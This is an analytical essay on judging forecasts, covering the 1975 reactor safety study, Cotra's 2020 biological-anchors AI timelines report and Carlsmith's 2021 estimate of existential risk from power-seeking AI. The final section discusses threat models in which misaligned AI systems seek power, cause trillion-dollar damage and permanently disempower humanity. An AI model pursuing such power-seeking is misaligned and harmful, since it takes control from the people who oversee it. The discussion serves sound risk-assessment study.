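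The utilities' research institute, EPRI, had replied to the Lewis report that the study was probably too pessimistic by a factor of 12. EPRI's contractor for the reply, Science Applications, had helped calculate the study's probabilities, so it was not impartial. EPRI's correction would lower the estimated probability of a meltdown from one in 20,000 per reactor-year to about one in 200,000. One meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years is about eight times as probable under the original estimate as under EPRI's, so this record supports the original estimate over EPRI's. It also supports the upper bound of one in 4,000 over the original estimate, but by less than 2 to 1.

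Worldwide, five power reactors have had major core melts in more than 20,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is at the team's upper bound. The comparison is rough, because Chernobyl was a reactor type the team did not study, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Tsunamis were on the Lewis group's list of eight kinds of event that could defeat several safety systems at once. The study also changed the risk it was measuring, because by 1978 the affected plants had dealt with a check valve problem that the study had ranked as the largest single contributor to core melt in one kind of reactor.

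### Showing overconfidence without knowing the direction

EPRI and the Lewis group disagreed about whether the study's estimate was too pessimistic, but both found its error bars too small, EPRI by a factor of 13.

They could agree because the two criticisms need different evidence. Testing the estimate of one in 20,000 well would require many more years of reactor operation. The range around it expresses how precisely the team's evidence determined that estimate, and that evidence was in the report, though it took patience to find.

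A range is too narrow if replacing a disputed assumption with one that experts find equally defensible moves the estimate outside it, whichever assumption is right. The team assumed, for instance, that radiation adds a fixed number of cancers to the normal rate. Some specialists thought it multiplies the normal rate, which could have made the estimate of cancers four times higher. Lewis and colleagues didn't know who was right, but they faulted the team for leaving out the second possibility.

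Readers can also check a stated uncertainty with arithmetic. If two independent quantities are each uncertain by a factor of 5, their product is uncertain by a factor of nearly 10, because the widths combine on a logarithmic scale as √2 × ln 5 = ln 9.7. A forecaster who multiplies several such quantities and still reports a factor of 5 has made a mistake. The core-melt figure, however, was a sum over many accident sequences, and independent errors in a sum partly cancel. A critic therefore has to show that the doubtful step affects the sequences that dominate the total. The control-rod calculation had caused the most uproar because it was precise enough for critics to prove it wrong, but the group admitted that it mattered no more than many others.

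Too narrow a range can matter even if the central figure is right. The team described its uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. Suppose one in 20,000 is the correct median, but the uncertainty is a factor of 20 instead of 5. The upper bound for 100 reactors then rises from one meltdown every 40 years to one every 10. The average risk more than triples, because widening the range raises the high values by more than it lowers the low ones. Both increases matter to a government deciding how much to spend on evacuation plans.

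An outside group can do this kind of work before any accident, as the AI evaluator METR now does with Anthropic's risk reports.

### Whether better procedure makes estimates more accurate

Most of the Lewis group's complaints were about procedure, yet the study's central estimate has held up fairly well. One case can't show whether good procedure usually leads to accurate estimates. Psychologists have studied this question by comparing people who must justify how they reached a judgment (process accountability) with people who answer only for the result (outcome accountability).

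Early experiments found advantages in holding people accountable for their reasoning rather than their results. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, found that people who expected to defend their reasoning put less additional money into a failing choice than people who expected to defend the result. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, found that process accountability improved calibration, while outcome accountability tended to make judgments noisier. But de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, found the advantage only in simpler tasks, where each clue adds its own fixed amount to the answer. The advantage disappeared when the meaning of one clue depended on another, which is often the case in forecasts about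 AI.

By contrast, the largest experiment favored accountability for outcomes over accountability for process. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for a ten-month tournament on world events. Process and outcome accountability both improved accuracy, but outcome accountability improved it more, and its lead grew with time. Forecasters accountable for their process were better at sharing useful knowledge with others. In an earlier study of the same tournaments, *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues found that less than an hour of training in sound forecasting habits improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%.

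Good procedure therefore seems to help modestly, but less than regular feedback does. Forecasters of a meltdown or an AI catastrophe get almost no feedback, so they can hardly be held accountable for their accuracy. Bad procedure in such a forecast is a reason to trust it less, but not, by itself, a reason to think the true figure is higher or lower.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe a similar problem in American intelligence agencies. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, politicians blamed the agencies for missing a threat, and after the invasion of Iraq, for imagining one. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong" because each round of blame pushes analysts toward the opposite mistake. Process rules could break this cycle, but they can become rituals that protect an agency without improving its forecasts. Tetlock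 and Mellers propose scoring forecasts for accuracy and then finding out which rules and training raise the scores. Mandel and Barnes (2014) showed in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* that an agency can do this scoring. They found that about 1,500 Canadian intelligence forecasts were quite accurate and somewhat underconfident.

### A checklist from the intelligence agencies

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, sets nine standards for how American intelligence analysts do their work. The standards are also a convenient checklist for judging other estimates. WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor safety study, is a useful example to apply them to, though it is much older than the directive.

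| What ICD 203 asks of an analysis | How WASH-1400 does |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of sources, data and methods | Partly: much detail, but very hard to trace |
| Express and explain uncertainty | Poorly: a range, but too narrow |
| Separate evidence from assumptions and judgments | Poorly: readers often could not tell measured probabilities from opinions |
| Consider alternatives | Poorly: only one model of how radiation adds to cancer rates |
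| Be relevant to the reader and address implications | Partly: useful to engineers, misleading to the public |
| Argue clearly and logically | Poorly |
| Explain changes from earlier judgments | Well: it explains why the 1957 study gave worse results |
| Make accurate judgments | Unknown in 1979, and still not certain |
| Use effective visual material | Poorly: charts of "fatalities" that leave out later cancers |

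Critics can check eight of the nine on the day an estimate appears. Only accuracy has to wait.

ICD 203 also assigns numerical ranges to words, such as 55% to 80% for "likely" and 5% to 20% for "very unlikely". The lowest band is 1% to 5%, so the scale has no term for an event with a yearly chance of one in 20,000. Analysts may not state a probability and their confidence in it in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Separating them would still have improved Rasmussen's summary.

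Applying such a checklist takes judgment. In *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), fifteen people used the ICD 203 criteria to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual ratings were unreliable even after training, but averages across several raters agreed well, and *Better Together* recommends at least three raters per report. A single critic's verdict that an organization did careless work is therefore weak evidence. The Lewis group's verdict deserves more weight because its seven members started with different opinions of the reactor study and spent a year reviewing it.

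## Open Philanthropy's 2020 report on AI timelines

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted a draft report on when developers would be able to build transformative AI, with a median estimate of about 2050. Other forecasters relied on the report for years, but by 2026 the dates they discussed mostly ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Nobody can score the forecast yet, because the question has not resolved. But Cotra based her estimate on forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, and several years of data now exist on each. A critic can therefore look for the forecasts that were wrong and ask whether she could have got them right in 2020.

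### From brains to a date

Open Philanthropy's 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), carries a notice that it is not the foundation's institutional view. It treats computation as the main obstacle to transformative AI (TAI) and asks when a developer could afford enough of it to train a "transformative model". Many copies of such a model, running at once, would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, according to Epoch AI's 2022 summary, *Grokking bioanchors*. The report measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP.

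The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so Cotra asked how much computation it took to produce one. That question has no single answer, so she used six, which she called biological anchors. For each, she estimated how much computation a developer would need with 2020 algorithms. She also assumed that better algorithms would reduce this amount over time, down to some limit.

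| Anchor | Basis | Median need in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight | Need halves every | Largest fall by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | Brain-sized network with one parameter per byte of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
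| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. In that case she assumed that nobody would build transformative AI this century.

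For the evolution anchor, Cotra took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs about 10⁴ operations a second. Multiplying that by the 10²¹ such animals alive at any time and the 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons appeared gives 10⁴¹ operations. For the lifetime anchor, she assumed 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ operations. She then raised this about a thousandfold, partly because AI systems learn much more slowly than children. GPT-3, for example, had already been trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text.

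The three horizon anchors come from a formula:

training computation = F × H × N

F is the computation the model performs while taking in as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra put it at 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. N is the number of stretches of experience of length H that the model needs, and it grows with the model's size. For the medium-horizon anchor, a typical H is 3 × 10⁴ seconds, about eight hours, and her medians imply an N of about 10¹⁴. The product of F, H and N is then 3 × 10³⁴.

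Cotra called horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty, with good reason. An Epoch AI researcher later tried to determine it in *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* and tentatively concluded that nobody can use it in practice to estimate what transformative AI requires.

Before settling on the weights, she also ruled out compute requirements below 10²³ operations and lowered the probability of those up to 10²⁷, because some company would probably have built transformative AI already if 10²³ were enough. The weights are her own judgment, and she expected other people's intuitions to differ.

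The other half of the model projects the price of computation and spending on training runs. She started in 2025 with a training run costing $1 billion, enough to buy 4 × 10²⁶ operations. From there, she assumed the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

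A rough version of the calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how these inputs produce a date. By 2040, the computation needed for training has halved ten times and reached its lower limit of 3 × 10³¹ operations, which is 75,000 times what $1 billion buys in 2025. Eighteen years of growth from 2025 multiplies spending by 512 and operations per dollar by 147, a combined factor of about 75,000. A developer can therefore afford to train the model in about 2043, or slightly later, because spending is close to its ceiling by then.

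Cotra did this with full probability distributions for the computation needed. The results were 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052 that she rounded to 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalls that the model's output was close to her overall view at the time, including about 15% by 2036.

### The forecast of algorithmic progress

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less computation. Forecasters combine this gain with the growth in raw computation into a single quantity, effective compute. Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained well-known image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, the best system of 2012, and recorded the computation used. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation than in 2012. The computation needed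 had halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7x a year.

Cotra had two other sources. In one, the time programs took to solve a standard set of optimization problems had halved every 13 months over 21 years. The other was a 2013 review of six fields by Katja Grace. Cotra chose not to examine it in detail and relied on a colleague's summary, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

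Cotra then assumed slower progress than her main source had reported, with the computation needed for training halving every 2 to 3.5 years, a gain of 1.2x to 1.4x a year. She thought the published rates would overstate progress toward transformative AI because image classification is a narrow task with a clear score, which large groups of researchers were trying to improve directly. Nobody could work directly on a transformative model that did not yet exist, so any gains would have to carry over from other work. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement before the total computation needed to train it fell by half.

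She wrote, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," and she had spent less time on this than on any of her other three main inputs. She saw "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and expected some readers to prefer a faster rate.

Epoch AI later measured the gain at about 3x a year, a halving every seven or eight months. The blogger Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, focuses on this gap. By his account, Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6x a year, while the measured figure was 10.7x.

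A simplified example shows how the gap affects the estimated date. Suppose transformative AI needs 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest models of 2020 used, and effective compute grows by a constant factor of r each year. The wait in years is then 12 divided by log₁₀ r.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 1.3x a year | 3.6x | 22 years | 2042 |
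| Algorithms improve at the 16-month rate | 4.7x | 18 years | 2038 |
| Rates as later measured | 10.7x | 12 years | 2032 |

The total error in this example is ten years. Cotra could have avoided four of them by using her main source without adjusting it. Most of the other six come from faster progress on language models than her main source had found for image classifiers, and a little over one comes from faster growth in computing power.

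### What she could have known in 2020

Cotra had reason to doubt that a trend measured over seven years would last for decades. But all the reasons Cotra gave for adjusting the rate pointed toward slower progress, and there was at least one good reason to expect faster progress. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and a study of how little compute researchers need to repeat an old result leaves out improvements that help only on harder problems. Alexander reports that later research found about a tenfold difference in the apparent speed of progress between easy and hard tasks.

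Hernandez and Brown's own paper contained a hint of faster progress. It reported that a newer translation system had matched an older one with 61 times less computation after three years, an improvement of nearly 4x a year. A comparison of just two systems was too little to base a forecast on, but it did show that 3x a year was possible. With another week on the question, Cotra might well have kept the 16-month halving time as her central estimate and allowed for something much faster, but she could hardly have settled on 3x. Even for image classifiers, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu didn't estimate a nine-month halving time until 2022.

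Her limits on total progress are harder to defend than her rate. She allowed the short-horizon anchor a 100-fold improvement by 2100, although her main source had just measured a 44-fold improvement in seven years. Progress would reach her limit in about nine years if it doubled every 16 months, and in a little over four years at 3x a year.

For the medium-horizon anchor, the limit on algorithmic progress affects the date more than the rate of progress does. In the rough calculation above, the compute requirement reaches its floor in 2040, three years before anyone can afford it. Switching to the 16-month halving time brings the floor forward to 2033, but the date stays at 2043 because after 2033 only cheaper chips and bigger budgets can make the training run affordable. Removing the limit as well moves the date to about 2039. With progress at 3x a year and no limit, the date is about 2032.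 A critic in 2020 could have done this arithmetic from the report and its spreadsheet.

### How far the measured rates support this story

Alexander drew on John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which puts newer data into a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson had extended Cotra's approach to account for AI speeding up AI research. The growth rates Crox gives differ somewhat from Alexander's. Crox compares about 12x a year, based on Epoch AI's data, with about 2.5x in Davidson's model.

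The two measured figures are close, and both include a 3x gain from algorithms. They differ on raw computation: Alexander puts its growth at 3.6x a year and Crox at 4x to 5x. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022) reports that training computation has doubled every six months since the start of the deep learning era, which is 4x a year.

Cotra's assumed growth rate is harder to state because it changes over time. A run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would be a few thousand times larger than GPT-3, which implies that raw computation grows 4x to 5x a year from 2020, very near the rate Epoch AI measured. After 2025, her inputs imply that effective compute, which includes algorithmic progress, grows only 2.3x to 2.6x a year. Alexander's 3.6x lies between these two rates. At a constant 2.5x, the wait in the simplified example would be 30 years, and the 16-month rate would cut it to 24.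 With either starting rate, using her main source unadjusted removes a third to two fifths of the error.

Alexander also makes the correction sound more complete than it was. He writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. In Crox's post, those numbers move the date from 2040 only to late 2034. Crox gets to about 2030 by also assuming that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks. This assumption lowers the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³², and Crox calls it the more debatable of the two changes. So perhaps half of the shift in Davidson's model comes from faster growth, and the rest comes from a lower estimate of the computation needed, on which there is still little evidence.

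### What critics said at the time

David Roodman, an economist who advised Open Philanthropy, reviewed a draft in April 2020, before the report was released. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he objected mainly to its "ecumenical" approach, which gives some weight to every anchor. When Cotra released the report, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux" and asked for corrections. This was good practice by the procedural standards that the reactor study failed. Anyone could open her spreadsheet and change an input. Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI 2027 project, did so and got a median of around 2030.

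Eliezer Yudkowsky's December 2021 critique, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works", rejects the whole method. He argued that a brain and an AI system may use computation so differently that the amount one uses is no guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would forecast the arrival of AI from the year when engineers could supply a computer with that much power. He also noted that AI forecasters have tended to give a median thirty years away, whatever year they were writing in.

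Another of Yudkowsky's arguments, recounted in Alexander's 2022 summary, *Bio Anchors*, came closer to the input that failed. If algorithms had become only about 50 times more efficient since before deep learning, researchers using the old techniques and 50 times the computation should be able to reproduce anything deep learning had achieved by 2021. Yudkowsky thought this was plainly false, and concluded that progress comes through shifts in the basic approach, which a smooth efficiency trend can't represent. He also expected that if current methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first.

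How much credit Yudkowsky deserves for this is disputed. Alexander credits him with the right direction but not the mechanism, because by early 2026 no paradigm shift had occurred and larger training runs had kept producing gains roughly as Cotra assumed. That seems a little ungenerous, since the argument about old techniques doesn't depend on a future paradigm shift. It implies that a 50-fold saving measured on an old task badly understates how much algorithms have improved on new ones, and later research found much the same thing. But Yudkowsky did not present the argument as a correction to one input, and he offered no better estimate of the rate of progress. The anchors, his main target, turned out to matter less. Alexander reports that dropping every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the forecast.

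In Alexander's summary, the blogger nostalgebraist mainly objected that the model was a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computation, would continue. Price was not the problem. But nostalgebraist also quoted, as an aside, Cotra's admission about algorithmic progress and noted that the forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. The broader point, that an elaborate model can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers, was correct.

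Marius Hobbhahn identified the failed input most directly. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), he argued that Cotra's rate was too slow, partly because language models seemed to be improving faster than image models. He also reduced her estimate of the computation needed and changed the weights, and with all these changes his median was 2036. But his own halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years implies a rate of 1.5x to 1.7x a year, which is hardly faster than the figure Cotra had started from and about half of what Epoch AI measured. Because he had two more years of evidence than she did and was paying close attention to this input, his estimate is good evidence that the rest of the error was hard to avoid in 2020.

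### Later revisions

In August 2022, about two years after the report, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. In a published discussion in November 2023, she gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for a somewhat different event, AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs.

Her more recent forecasts cover shorter periods. In December 2024 she registered predictions for the end of 2025. When she scored them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, her benchmark forecasts had been too high and her forecasts of AI companies' revenue much too low. In a 2026 post there, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written after she had moved to METR, she called software forecasts she had made only weeks earlier "much too conservative". Alexander supposes that her timeline is now earlier than 2040. Her errors about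 AI's economic and practical abilities have mostly been underestimates, which is a little worrying, although her benchmark forecasts for 2025 erred in the other direction.

Alexander's overall verdict on the 2020 report is friendly. He thinks Cotra was right that more computation would drive progress and that effective compute would measure it well, at a time when many people doubted both. But one wrong input was enough to make her date wrong. Years earlier, nostalgebraist had complained that Cotra spent her time on the wrong things. That criticism is partly fair, because she knew which input she had neglected, and an error in a fixed growth rate compounds over decades, whereas an error of a factor of ten in an anchor moves the date once, by a few years. Still, it would be unfair to expect her to have known that this particular input would be wrong. She had named horizon length as her largest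 uncertainty, with plausible values from one second to several years.

### Whether the median or the spread is easier to fault

A median of 2050 doesn't look careless next to other forecasts from the period. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, or by about 2061. The wording mattered a great deal, because researchers gave an average answer of more than a century when asked instead when machines would take over all human jobs. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, which estimated the chance of human-level AI mainly from how long people had been trying to build it, gave about 8% by 2036, compared with Cotra's 15%. Daniel Dewey's undated *Fermi estimate of future training runs* found human-level training runs most clearly plausible for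 huge national projects 20 to 50 years away.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, among those who had forecast AI from the growth of computation before Cotra did. Both had published earlier dates than hers. Kurzweil had long said 2029, and Legg had estimated about 2028. Their dates now look better than Cotra's, but they had less evidence for them, and Hans Moravec, another early forecaster who used the same approach, expected supercomputers powerful enough for AI by about 2010. In 2020, a careful reader would have struggled to explain why Legg deserved more trust than Moravec.

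Showing that the median was unreasonable would require showing that no sensible person could have assumed slower algorithmic progress than the 16-month rate, and the evidence available in 2020 doesn't show that. The spread is easier to fault. The overall range was wide, with a 10th percentile of 2031 and a 90th percentile after 2100, but nearly all of that width came from uncertainty about the anchors. Cotra entered algorithmic progress as a single number for each anchor, so it added almost nothing to the range, even though it was the input she had researched least and she saw massive room for judgment about it. Hobbhahn made this objection in 2022, and it doesn't depend on knowing how AI developed after the report.

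The missing uncertainty mattered most for early dates. Cotra's inputs allow a training run of about 9 × 10²⁷ operations by 2030. If the compute required halves every three years, the short-horizon anchor still needs about a hundred times more. If the requirement instead falls threefold each year without limit, the run is about fifty times larger than needed. Suppose Cotra had given the faster rate a one-in-five chance, and that it would have put both the short-horizon and lifetime anchors, with their combined weight of 25%, within reach by 2030. Her 8% probability for that date would then have become about 11%. Correcting this fault with the evidence available in 2020 would therefore have raised the early probability only modestly.

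According to Epoch AI, Cotra thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because of obstacles such as regulation, and understated it in the long term, because researchers would find approaches other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the report on different grounds in his 2021 Cold Takes essay *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that if training one enormous model is a brute-force route to transformative AI, then the year when that becomes affordable is a rough upper limit on the wait, and an earlier arrival wouldn't contradict the estimate. This defense works well for the late end of the report's range, which gave people who expected nothing for centuries a reason to reconsider. It can't justify a low probability for early dates, because an upper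 limit isn't evidence against a much earlier arrival.

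## Open Philanthropy's 2021 estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI

Seven months after Cotra posted her report on when transformative AI might arrive, her colleague Joseph Carlsmith posted one on the risk of AI systems seizing power. He put the chance that this would cause an existential catastrophe before 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, thought 77% was a bit too low, while a panel of superforecasters put the chance at 1%.

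In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to get his estimate and gave reasons for each. A critic could dispute a particular probability, or argue that multiplying so many was bound to give too low an answer. Like Cotra's report, Carlsmith's gave his own views and not Open Philanthropy's, though critics later argued about its influence on the foundation's grants.

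### The six premises

Carlsmith's full report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), is about AI systems that make and carry out plans and that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over people would do for them. More power helps with almost any objective, so Carlsmith worried that such systems would seek it in ways their designers did not intend. Researchers in the field call systems that would do so misaligned.

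Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
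| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the 65% on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on Open Philanthropy's research. He expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many jobs, but gave a 20% chance that collections of specialized programs could do the same work without them.

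He was less sure about the third premise. Developers choose systems by how they behave in training and can't directly set or inspect their objectives, so a fully aligned system seemed hard to build. But training hard against the power-seeking that developers can observe might do much to prevent it, and he expected tests to expose many dangerous systems before release.

A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to give warning before damage reached that scale, but he also expected some developers to be careless and governments to cooperate badly. People might still regain control after such damage, so he gave the fifth premise only 40%. He admitted he had not thought much about the sixth.

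He presented the 5% figure as uncertain. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and when he tried low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one caused by a system that nobody meant to deploy. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it. Readers of the 1975 reactor study got much less help in judging how far to trust its figures.

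The range is wide partly because multiplying the probabilities compounds small changes to several premises. The table below changes the first five probabilities and leaves the sixth at 95%.

| Change to each of the first five premises | Their values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points lower | 55%, 70%, 30%, 55%, 30% | 1.8% |
| None | 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% | 5.1% |
| 10 points higher | 75%, 90%, 50%, 75%, 50% | 12% |
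| 20 points higher | 85%, 100%, 60%, 85%, 60% | 25% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. Raising his probability for each of the first five premises by ten percentage points would be enough to produce an estimate that high. He gave no reasons or new probabilities for the premises in the note, so readers can't check the revision as closely as the original estimate.

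### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had already given a name, the "multiple stage fallacy", to what he thought was wrong with estimates of this kind. An entry of that title in the online encyclopedia Arbital recounts his example, a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and so at most 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

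The multiplication is correct because the probability that several things all happen equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Yudkowsky objects to the numbers people put in. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) reproduces Yudkowsky's argument that forecasters judge the later stages based on what they believe today, when they should imagine what they would believe if every earlier stage had already happened.

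Suppose there is a 10% chance that Trump is a strong candidate. If he is, he has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and if not, 45%. His chance of passing the first stage is then about 50%. If he passes four stages, the probability that he is strong rises to 64%, and he has a 59% chance of passing the last two. At the start, his chance of passing all six is 6%, about four times what multiplying six chances of 50% would give.

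People may also be reluctant to give extreme probabilities, because high confidence looks like overconfidence. If the right probability for each of six steps is 95% and a cautious forecaster gives each one 80%, the product falls from 74% to 26%. The evidence that forecasters give probabilities too close to 50% is mixed. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, averages of many independent forecasts became more accurate when researchers pushed them toward 0 or 100%, but the forecasts of superforecaster teams did not need this correction.

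Nate Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will tend to give each about 50%, and the product will be near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% estimate lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

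Soares also objected to Carlsmith's choice of which outcome to break into steps. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, so humanity survives if any one of them goes right. One could instead list what survival requires, which in Soares's example was at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research community. A cautious person might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares did not endorse these numbers, but used them to show that whichever outcome one divides into steps tends to look unlikely.

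Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, had a related worry that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to picture one or a few systems escaping control, when safety requires that no developer deploys a dangerous system. To illustrate with invented numbers, if twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying one, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them did.

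### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith had anticipated some of this. An appendix to his report reduces the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product is still about 5%. The unrounded product, 4.6%, should strictly be no lower than the 5.1% from six premises, because the shorter argument drops the premise about incentives and so covers more cases. But every input is rounded to the nearest 5%, so the difference is not meaningful. He conceded that he was already used to thinking in six premises, which makes the shorter version a weak check.

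Carlsmith's main reply was that some claims do require many things to happen. In the exchange with Soares, he gave the example of a person who wins the lottery and soon afterwards gets hit by lightning while a shark is eating him. Multiplying the probabilities is appropriate in that case. A good version of a multi-step argument divides it where its parts are actually separate, and if some hidden factor links the steps, it makes that factor a premise. He thought his own premises were close to the minimum: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

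Estimates made without separate steps can also be biased. In a comment on the draft report, Carlsmith pointed out that a forecaster who judges the conclusion directly may not notice how many conditions it depends on. Tim van Gelder discusses this opposite error in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016). A burglar with an independent 90% chance of opening each of ten locks has only about a 35% chance of opening them all, and many people would guess higher.

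Carlsmith replied that Soares's argument about the path to survival works only if all three requirements are necessary. Humanity might survive with less than twenty years' warning, for instance. If humanity has a 50% chance of surviving when one or more requirements are missing, the overall chance of survival in Soares's example rises from 22.5% to 61%.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI made a simpler objection in another comment on the draft report. He pointed out that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that it won't happen, which seemed to him very high. But 77% is a confident claim too, and most specific events deserve a low probability until there is good evidence for them. To support his objection, Bensinger would have to argue that the evidence for this event is already strong.

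### A fallacy or a disagreement about premises

If the number of steps determines the estimate, the same person should give a lower figure when the argument has more steps. Soares tried this on himself. He got 77% with three premises and 69% with Carlsmith's six (85% × 100% × 90% × 95% × 95% × 100%), a drop of about a tenth. Carlsmith's estimate didn't fall at all. Both men knew their earlier answers, so a better test would give the long and short versions to different people. Still, an effect of a tenth can't explain much of the more than thirteenfold gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 69%.

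Soares's and Carlsmith's answers to the individual premises better explain the gap between their estimates. Soares gave 90% to the premise that alignment would be difficult, and Carlsmith gave it 40%. For the premise that the damage would grow into a total loss of human power, Soares gave 95% and Carlsmith 40%. Those two premises account for about two thirds of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

Soares had reasons for both figures that did not depend on multiplying probabilities. He thought a sufficiently capable AI could design microscopic machines that would kill everyone at once, and that a small improvement in its thinking might take it from harmless to unstoppable. If so, few AI systems would do a trillion dollars of damage and then stop. Carlsmith expected AI's abilities to improve more gradually, as aircraft did, which would give people time to react.

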